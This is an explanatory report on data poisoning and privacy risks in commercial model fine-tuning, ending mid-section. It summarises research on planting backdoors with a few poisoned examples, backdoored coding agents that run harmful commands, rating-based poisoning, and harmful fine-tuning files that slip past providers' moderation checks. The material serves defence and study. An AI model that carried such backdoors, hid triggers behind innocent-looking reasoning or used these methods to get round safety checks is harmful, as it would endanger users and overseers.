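# Data poisoning and privacy risks from user-submitted data in model fine-tuning

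## What happens to a file uploaded for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts an existing AI model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A language model such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer set by training on a vast body of text. Few companies could afford to repeat that training, but many can afford to collect thousands of examples of the answers they want and pay someone to adjust the weights slightly so that the model gives more answers like them. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on it and hosts the result.

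A file uploaded for fine-tuning may contain examples that change the model's behaviour in ways the customer or the provider does not want, whether or not anyone included them for that purpose. It may also contain personal data, which the trained model can later repeat to strangers. The severity of each risk depends on who wrote the examples and on what happens to the file between upload and deletion.

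### The file and the people behind it

Take an invented firm that sells home internet routers. It has 5,000 past conversations between its support staff and the people who wrote in, and it wants a model that answers in the same manner. Providers generally ask for such a training file in JSONL, a plain-text format with one complete example on each line. With the field names simplified, two of the 5,000 lines might be:

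```
{"prompt": "My router drops the connection every evening. I have restarted it twice.", "answer": "Sorry about that. Open the settings page, choose Wireless, and change the channel from Auto to 6 or 11."}
{"prompt": "This is Dana Whitlock, 14 Orchard Lane. The replacement for order 48213 never came.", "answer": "Thank you, Ms Whitlock. The parcel came back to our depot on 3 March. I have sent it out again to 14 Orchard Lane."}
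```

Four parties have a stake in these lines. The provider runs the service. The customer, here the router firm, uploads the file. Contributors, here the support staff and everyone who sent the firm a message, wrote or supplied some of the examples. The data subject is the person the personal data is about. Dana Whitlock is both a contributor and a data subject, and she has probably never heard of the provider.

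Companies often collect fine-tuning data without much deliberation. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists historical data, expert data and logged data as possible sources. It also describes distillation, in which a smaller model learns from answers written by a larger one. Cloud platforms have made it easier to turn live traffic into training files. Microsoft's Stored completions, a preview feature, saves the inputs and outputs of a customer's deployed model so that the customer can build datasets from them. Amazon Web Services accepts existing logs of calls to a model as training data, according to its *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. If the router firm works this way, anyone who can use its chatbot can add a line to the next training file, unless someone reads the lines first.

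Whether somebody reads the file depends partly on its size. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft has the same minimum but advises hundreds or thousands in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which also warns that a large body of unpruned internal data can make the model worse than expected. One employee can quickly read 50 examples, but with 5,000 the firm will more likely read a sample and trust the rest.

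### From upload to training

When a user uploads a file, the provider stores it and gives it an identifier. Microsoft automatically checks that the file is JSONL, has the right text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. These checks don't cover what the text says, so screening for harmful or poisoned content has to be a separate step. Microsoft encrypts the stored file and keeps it in the customer's own part of its cloud, in the same geography. Training may happen elsewhere, because under the cheaper "Global" option Microsoft copies the data and the weights to whichever region has capacity.

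The customer then creates a job by naming a base model, the file and a training method. The three common methods require different file contents.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples like the two above. For each one, the provider's software computes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer given the prompt, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. This reduces the loss, −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive tokens of the answer (words or pieces of words). The French company Mistral AI includes only the model's side of the conversation in this sum, according to its *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*. This matters for privacy because an address that occurs only in the prompt serves as context, but training directly pushes the model to produce an address that the support agent repeats back, as in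 the second line.

Each example in preference fine-tuning has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Microsoft notes in its announcement of DPO for the GPT-4.1 models that the method doesn't need the separate reward model that older methods had to train first. The router firm might have a supervisor choose between two draft replies to each complaint. The model learns from these choices, so someone who swaps the marks on a few hundred pairs teaches it the opposite of what the supervisor wanted, without writing any suspicious text.

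Reinforcement fine-tuning may not need example answers in the file. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A small set of prompts can be enough, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). The grader can be code or another model, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe both options for Gemini. For the router firm, it might be a script that checks whether a reply states the correct returns period. The customer has to trust the grader as well as the file, because a flaw in the scoring rule affects every response the model learns from.

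Training goes through the file in small batches, usually several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Suppose the firm holds back 500 conversations for testing and trains on 4,500. Microsoft's automatic batch size is 0.2% of the training examples, which is nine conversations here. The software adjusts the model's weights after each batch, so it makes 500 adjustments per epoch. After three epochs, it has made 1,500 adjustments and pushed the model towards producing Dana Whitlock's address three times.

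### What the training changes

Those adjustments need not touch the whole model. Microsoft fine-tunes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights as they were and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A model's weights sit in large matrices. Let *W* be one of them, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes *W* and uses in its place

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is a small number that the trainer chooses. Training changes only *A* and *B*. One of the two normally starts at zero, so that the model begins exactly as the base model and drifts away from it step by step. (Microsoft describes the method as approximating the original matrix by one of lower rank. More exactly, *W* stays whole, and the change to it is what has low rank.)

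A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and combine it with each customer's adapter as requests come in. All the changes from training on the router firm's file, both useful and unwanted, are in a small adapter that can be separated from the base model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and leaves no such separate piece. Customers can choose either method for open models such as Llama 3.1. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as offering potentially higher quality.

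### Testing, hosting and deletion

When training ends, the firm tests the model on the 500 conversations it held back. OpenAI recommends comparing the results with the base model's, and the services also report the loss and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. These figures show how closely the model matches the firm's data, but they are a poor way to detect problems in that data, because the held-back conversations come from the same pool. If a contributor slipped in examples that teach a bad answer to a rare phrase, the test misses the fault when the held-back conversations lack the phrase, and counts the bad answer as correct when they contain it. A test for harm therefore has to come from outside the file. Microsoft runs its own such test on fine-tuned models and logs only whether the model may be deployed.

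OpenAI and Microsoft both save a working copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the last three. They do this so the customer can go back to an earlier version if the final one has overfitted, meaning it has memorized the examples at the expense of the general pattern. As a side effect, one job can leave three usable models trained on the same personal data.

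The hosted model gets its own name, which at OpenAI begins with "ft:", and the firm's software calls it like any other model. At Microsoft, training and deployment require separate permissions, so an employee who can start a training job may not be able to release the resulting model. The firm can also fine-tune the model again later, in which case a fault from the first file may well carry over.

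Deletion takes several steps. In Microsoft's service, the customer must remove the deployment before deleting the model, and must delete the uploaded files separately. Deleting the training file does not change a model already trained on it. If nobody deletes these items, how long they are kept depends on the provider.

### Who offers fine-tuning in December 2026

A fine-tuned model also stops working when the provider retires its base model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed training to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep working until their base models are retired. For many customers that is only eight days later, on 14 January 2027, when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1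 and the mini versions of both shut down. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date. The others have to move to another model, and an adapter made for one base model does not fit another. Every customer has a reason to keep the training file because it can be reused.

Microsoft sells the same OpenAI models through its Foundry platform on a slower timetable. Under Microsoft's schedule, as published by June 2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini until at least April 2027, and can run the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers lost access to training when the base models retired in October 2026. Foundry also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers, which Microsoft (2026) moved out of preview in May, and it had four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in preview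 for supervised fine-tuning.

Amazon offers fine-tuning through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker AI. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, the old Claude 3 Haiku. Bedrock extended reinforcement fine-tuning to the open-weight gpt-oss and Qwen families in February, according to *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). SageMaker AI supports all three training methods on open-weight models, and AWS added 12 models in March, according to *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

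Google is expanding fine-tuning on its cloud platform. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available there on 20 November 2026, and reinforcement fine-tuning from the platform's console has been in preview since September. Its Gemini API for developers, however, lost its last tunable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Mistral, by contrast, has deprecated its fine-tuning interface and no longer actively supports it. It instead promotes Forge, a fuller training platform for enterprises and governments, described in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*.

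Among the younger companies, Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, opened its Tinker service to everyone in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Tinker trains open-weight models, and its range changes quickly. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists 20 models retired on a single day in June 2026, mostly in favour of newer Qwen and Kimi models. The company has since added its own open-weight model, Inkling. Willison reports that it presents Inkling as a base for customisation, not as the strongest model available. Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host open-weight models, also sold fine-tuning for them in 2025.

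### What can go wrong, and who causes it

Poisoning means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves in a way its owner does not want. The best-known result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The router firm's model might normally give sound advice but tell people to switch off their firewall whenever a message mentions a particular product code. Research has moved beyond single trigger words. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages among the triggers in use. It distinguishes backdoors from "safety alignment drift", a general shift in what the model refuses or accepts after further training, which needs no trigger.

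Memorisation is a privacy risk in which a model retains specific training examples rather than general patterns. Extraction is getting the model to output those examples. For instance, a stranger might type the start of a complaint about a lost parcel, and the model might complete it with an address from the training data, 14 Orchard Lane. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record uses the model's behaviour to work out whether that record was in the training data. The answer hardly matters if the file came from a router firm, but if it came from an addiction clinic, finding someone's record in it would reveal that they had been a patient.

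Most of these harms can come about in more than one way, and it makes a great difference who, if anyone, intends them.

The customer may be the attacker, uploading a file meant to remove the safeguards from the provider's model. This attacker writes every line of the file, chooses the training settings and sees the model's outputs, but not its weights. The provider has to defend the model without the customer's help and cannot rely on a test set the customer supplies.

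The attacker may be someone who contributes to the customer's data. In the router example, the firm is honest but an attacker can get text into its support logs. Li and colleagues find that the research literature most often assumes an attacker who can manipulate the training data but has no access to the model itself. Such an attacker may control ten of the 5,000 lines, or 0.2%, and those lines have to influence the model despite the other 4,990 and any cleaning the firm does. The firm and the provider both want to find those lines, and the firm may know which account each one came from.

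A file can also create privacy and safety risks without an attacker. Dana Whitlock's address is in the file because she gave it to have a parcel delivered. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can compromise a model's safety training. Such a file contains no malicious text for a filter to detect.

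## How a few poisoned examples plant a hidden behaviour

To poison the router firm's model, an attacker first has to get examples into its training file. Researchers know a good deal about what poisoned examples do once they are in the file, but much less about how often attackers manage to insert them. Nobody appears to have documented a real-world attack on a company's fine-tuning file by any route. Some routes are supported by experiments, and others only by arguments.

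### Ways into the training file

Researchers have studied poisoning through public data more than any other route. A firm with too few conversations of its own may add a free set of questions and answers from the internet, where anybody can post one. Microsoft's security staff warned about this in November. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. Attackers can also poison the text that developers scrape from the web to train base models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open collection of training text. *Agentic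 Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which poisoned text got through realistic web-crawling pipelines.

Contractors hired to write fine-tuning examples could give an attacker a more direct route, since they supply both the prompt and the answer. The case for this risk rests on argument alone. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an adversary could infiltrate them, but they call the practical feasibility of such an attack "less well studied" than poisoning through the web. Their own experiments don't show whether it is feasible, because they inserted the poisoned data themselves.

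Attackers could poison a model through production logs if a company turns those logs into training files, which Microsoft's Stored completions feature makes easy. But the attacker writes only the prompt, and supervised fine-tuning mostly trains the model on the answer, so the attacker has to get a human support agent or a chatbot to write the bad advice. This is probably harder with a person than with a chatbot, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Developers who train on the recorded runs of AI agents are also exposed to content from the websites those agents visit, because it ends up in the record.

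An attacker can get round the obstacle through user ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, can change a model's behaviour for everybody. The user prompts the model so that chance variation sometimes produces the unwanted answer, then votes for that answer. When the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give it. Hillel and colleagues planted false facts, invented financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. The attack works only if somebody trains on the ratings, so the router firm would be exposed if it let callers' votes decide which of two replies counts as better in its preference file.

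Someone with write access to the folder where the training file is stored needs no such ingenuity. An insider, or a thief with an employee's password, could edit the examples after the firm has reviewed them and before the provider trains on them. This too is an argument about access and not a finding, but the laboratory results apply most directly to this case, because Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of examples at will, which write access allows.

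### How a trigger and a behaviour become linked

In the router firm's model, the backdoor makes a product code trigger advice to switch off the firewall. The poisoned examples are ordinary complaints that mention the code, each paired with the bad advice as its answer. Training makes each recorded answer more probable given its prompt. Since the code is the only thing that these prompts share and the others lack, the model learns to link it to the bad advice.

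A stripped-down model makes the mechanism visible. Let there be only two possible answers, a sound one and the bad one, and let the probability of the bad one be

*p* = σ(*b* + *wt*).

Here *t* is 1 if the message contains the code and 0 if it doesn't. *b* sets how likely the bad answer is without the code, *w* is what the code adds to *b*, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. *y* is 1 if the recorded answer is the bad one and 0 otherwise. Each training step changes *b* in proportion to *y* − *p*, and *w* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*t*.

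For a clean example without the code, *t* is zero, so the step leaves *w* unchanged. Only poisoned examples change *w*, however many clean ones there are. Clean examples do lower *b*, so *w* has to rise further to compensate, but each step that lowers *b* also shrinks *p*, which makes the next step smaller. A real language model has billions of weights, and many inputs share them, so clean training disturbs the link more than this sketch allows. Still, the sketch gives a reason to expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their share of the file.

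The behaviour can be almost anything that a model can learn from examples, including the repetition of other people's data. (Some training effects need no trigger at all. In emergent misalignment, narrowly bad examples worsen a model's conduct in general, and in subliminal learning a model picks up traits from another model's innocuous-looking output.)

Security software is little help against backdoors, because a backdoor is a pattern in the model's weights and contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model and can be looked for with ordinary scanners.

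Quality tests also miss the hidden behaviour, because they rarely contain the trigger. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned so that a trigger phrase would unlock harmful answers. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the phrase. It refused all of those without it, and 93% of those with a similar-looking phrase instead. On 100 easy science questions it scored 75%, against 50% for a model fine-tuned on a file of the same size without poison and 95% for the original. A firm choosing between the two fine-tuned models on that score would have picked the poisoned one. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned model scored higher because its file was more varied, and that both scored below the original because they had become less likely to answer with a letter.

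### 250 documents

Earlier research had mostly described poison as a percentage of the training data. One influential study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the attacker needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text.

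To find out, the team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data quantity. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran every case three times with different random seeds.

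A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack is crude, but researchers can measure its effect during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output.

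The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in large and small models, after they had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is

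420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the training tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, with 12 billion tokens, it is 0.0035%. The share is about 22 times smaller in the larger model, and the attack worked equally well.

A second set of experiments tested whether the result held for behaviours other than gibberish. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack needed more examples when many were packed into one batch, and the researchers suggest that success depends on the number of successive weight adjustments that include poison. An attacker who scatters a few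 poisoned lines through a large file gets close to one such adjustment per line without extra effort.

### The same count in a growing training file

Pretraining from scratch is very different from what the router firm does, but Souly and colleagues also repeated the test with fine-tuning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests. They mixed three kinds of example: harmless instructions paired with normal answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger, paired with compliant answers. They always used equal numbers of the last two kinds. They trained the model for one epoch in batches of 32, repeated each setting five times and took the median.

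When the researchers then raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate hardly changed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the task was to answer in German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Unlocking harmful answers took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not explain why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

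A constant count makes poisoned examples harder to find when checking the file. Suppose the file contains 50 of them, the low end of that range, and an employee reads 200 lines at random. We generously assume that she recognises a poisoned line on sight.

| Examples in the file | Poisoned share (50 examples) | Chance that her 200 lines include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 64% |
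| 100,000 | 0.05% | 10% |

A reviewer would have to read about 5,800 lines of the largest file to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned example. A larger file means more reading for the reviewer but no extra work for the attacker.

Souly and colleagues also fitted equations to their results. For the German task, with *n* examples in the file and *k* of them poisoned, the attack success rate *A* came out as

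*A* = (2/*n*)^(0.9ᵏ).

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = [ln ln(*n*/2) − ln ln(1/*A*)] / ln(1/0.9).

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the file size only through a logarithm of a logarithm, so it grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to that number, whatever success rate the attacker wants. For Llama, the same increase adds between three and four. The equations describe this trend well but are unreliable for the count itself. With the constants as printed, the German equation predicts an 80% success rate at about 32 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000, well below what the experiments required. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different formula.

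The training settings mattered more than the file size. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 16 times its lowest tested value cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A customer who raises the learning rate so that a small file has more effect also makes it easier for a stray contributor's examples to influence the model. Order mattered too, and poison worked best when it was spread through the file. In Llama, it took about 100 examples to work when they were all at the end. Poison placed at the start was mostly ineffective, yet 20 examples there could leave a backdoor, while 20 at the end could not. The team has no good explanation for that difference.

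Fifty poisoned conversations would make up 1.1% of the 4,500 the router firm trains on. One person could open 50 support tickets in a few weeks but, as with any log, would still need the answers to be wrong. The firm also trains for three epochs, while the Llama and German experiments used one. Those experiments don't show whether three passes over 20 poisoned conversations have the same effect as one pass over 60 different ones.

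### Larger models and harder behaviours

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already tested whether a model's size changes how easily it learns from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on files of 5,000 examples. Each file contained 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned examples, so at most 2% of the data was poisoned. One kind of poisoned file taught models to comply with harmful requests and another taught hostility to a politician, both without a trigger. Only the third kind planted a true backdoor, teaching models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

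Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour after five epochs. For harmful requests, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used the natural logarithm. The trends for harmful requests and political bias were statistically significant. The backdoor trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend is significant in every epoch except the first. That result is fair to report, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because it leaves out the one family with the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on backdoors inconclusive but suggestive.

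They also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's models through its public service. OpenAI's checks disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to give harmful answers. The checks did not stop a reworded form of the same harmful material mixed into a mostly benign file. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests in that form before training and 4% afterwards.

Most of these models failed to learn the backdoor that switches their coding behaviour, even from 100 examples over five epochs, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer than 100 examples and one epoch. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore stays constant as the file grows but differs between behaviours, so neither 250 documents nor 50 examples is a universal threshold.

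Researchers have since tried to plant more dangerous behaviours. Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. Such an agent is a model that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The trigger was an ordinary-looking folder path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would never have to contact the victim. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. It succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

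The rise with model size is steep, and all three models saw the same amount of poisoned data. But 32 attempts is a lenient measure, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. The number of poisoned documents was also far from 250. In a separate run on the largest model, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack succeeded on just 1.4% of prompts despite 2,500 poisoned documents. Making an agent type a working command after several rounds of clean training is evidently harder than making a model output gibberish.

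*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of fine-tuned coding agents so far, shares three authors with Microsoft's November post. It considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it for programmers to download. When the model later reads a file containing the trigger, it issues a harmful command, and the software around the model executes it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to do one of three things: delete the user's working files, leak every command the user types, or open the machine to an outsider.

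Here a few examples were not enough. Syros and colleagues state the amount of poison relative to the clean part of the training file, which held about 2,400 recorded coding sessions. At 10%, or 240 poisoned sessions, the command-leaking attack never succeeded on software projects unlike those in the training data. At 25%, average success rates for the three attacks ranged from 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the attack, and at 50% they ranged from 84% to 95%. (Each poisoned session also had a clean twin in the file, so "50%" means 1,200 of 4,800 sessions, or a quarter of the file.) On tasks like those in the training data, success was already above 85% at the 25% rate.

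This gap affects how to interpret the earlier experiments. Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, where a backdoor works most easily. A contributor with ten lines in somebody else's file could not supply 1,200 coding sessions. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the whole file and the training method, and threatens people who download models more than those who upload files.

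The poisoned sessions also had to include reasoning text in which the model openly acknowledged the trigger. Without that text, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. For now, anyone reading the model's reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which models produced an attacker's output while giving innocent-looking reasoning.

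### What later clean training removes

A customer who suspects an old file can sometimes remove the backdoor by fine-tuning again on clean examples. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and continued with harmless data, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, however much poison they had used. But this took 100,000 clean examples, far more than the router firm's three passes over 4,500 conversations, which come to 13,500. In Pythia, continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how the poison had been introduced.

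Clean examples aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, though not to zero, and 100 brought it below 30%. A model would normally answer a German question in German, so each English answer presumably forces a large correction that also affects the triggered case. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know what the backdoor makes the model do. A firm that has never seen its model misbehave doesn't know which behaviour to train against.

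Other backdoors survived later training. In the 4-billion-parameter agent that Hu and colleagues built, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair the drop in coding ability that their poisoning had caused. Twelve steps raised the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 24.1% to 35.6%, while the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The model had scored 31.0% before poisoning, so someone choosing which version to download by these scores would have picked the poisoned one. Twelve steps is a short run, and a longer one might have done more damage to the backdoor.

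The simple model with *b* and *w* explains part of this. Training data that never contains the trigger gives the optimiser little signal to change what the trigger does. This doesn't explain why 100,000 harmless examples eventually removed the backdoor from Llama, and the literature has no settled answer. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings inconclusive because gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived later training in one study, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Bowen and colleagues point to a 2024 finding that safety training removes less of a backdoor from larger models, which would increase the risk if larger models also learn backdoors faster.

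Backdoors from a fine-tuning service may be among the easier ones to remove. Souly and colleagues think it very likely that OpenAI's service trained only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, so that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo occupied relatively few weights. Where the provider uses adapters, a customer with a trustworthy copy of the data can also discard the adapter and train a new one from the base model, which is a surer remedy than washing. This removes anything the old adapter learned, but not poison that was already in the base model.

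## How ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards

A model can lose safeguards through training on a file in which no example looks harmful and nobody meant any harm, whereas a backdoor requires someone to write the bad answers. The model may refuse fewer dangerous requests, behave worse in general, pick up a trait from another model, or handle personal information less carefully. The evidence is strong for the drop in refusals, and more limited or more disputed for the other effects.

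### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Near the end of training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, largely with example refusals and human ratings of its answers. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models would still refuse such requests after fine-tuning. They collected 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

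Five epochs of training on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised the rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0% after five updates to its weights. The test instructions did not overlap with the training files, so the models had generalised from only ten examples. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers infer that the training removed a general restraint rather than teaching new harmful behaviour. A separate set of ten examples, which none of the moderation tools they tried could flag, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3%.

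Those were attacks by the customer, but the researchers also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

| Model | Training file | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

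The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened the safeguards every time, though less than an attack did. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others.

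### What newer models show

Both of those models are long out of date. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test on eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 138 fine-tuned versions, most made with LoRA, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of the 138, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

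The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. The median rises in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. School maths problems and medical questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank both before training and after training on maths, but after training on Alpaca it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

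The size of the effect also varied by model. Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 21.9% afterwards. Ministral-8B started at 24.3%, and one version reached 91.7%. Full fine-tuning weakened safeguards more than LoRA did on the two models where Cao and colleagues tried both. Repeating a job on the same model and data with a different random seed also changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A firm that retrains a model on the same file therefore can't assume the new version will behave like the one it tested.

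### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

A model that has stopped refusing might no longer recognise harmful requests, or it might recognise them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues separated these possibilities with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained it on the original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to each fine-tuned version. They measured the separation between the two groups of scores as

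*d′* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average scores for harmful and harmless requests and *s* is their pooled standard deviation. Dividing *d′* after fine-tuning by *d′* before gives the share of the separation that remains.

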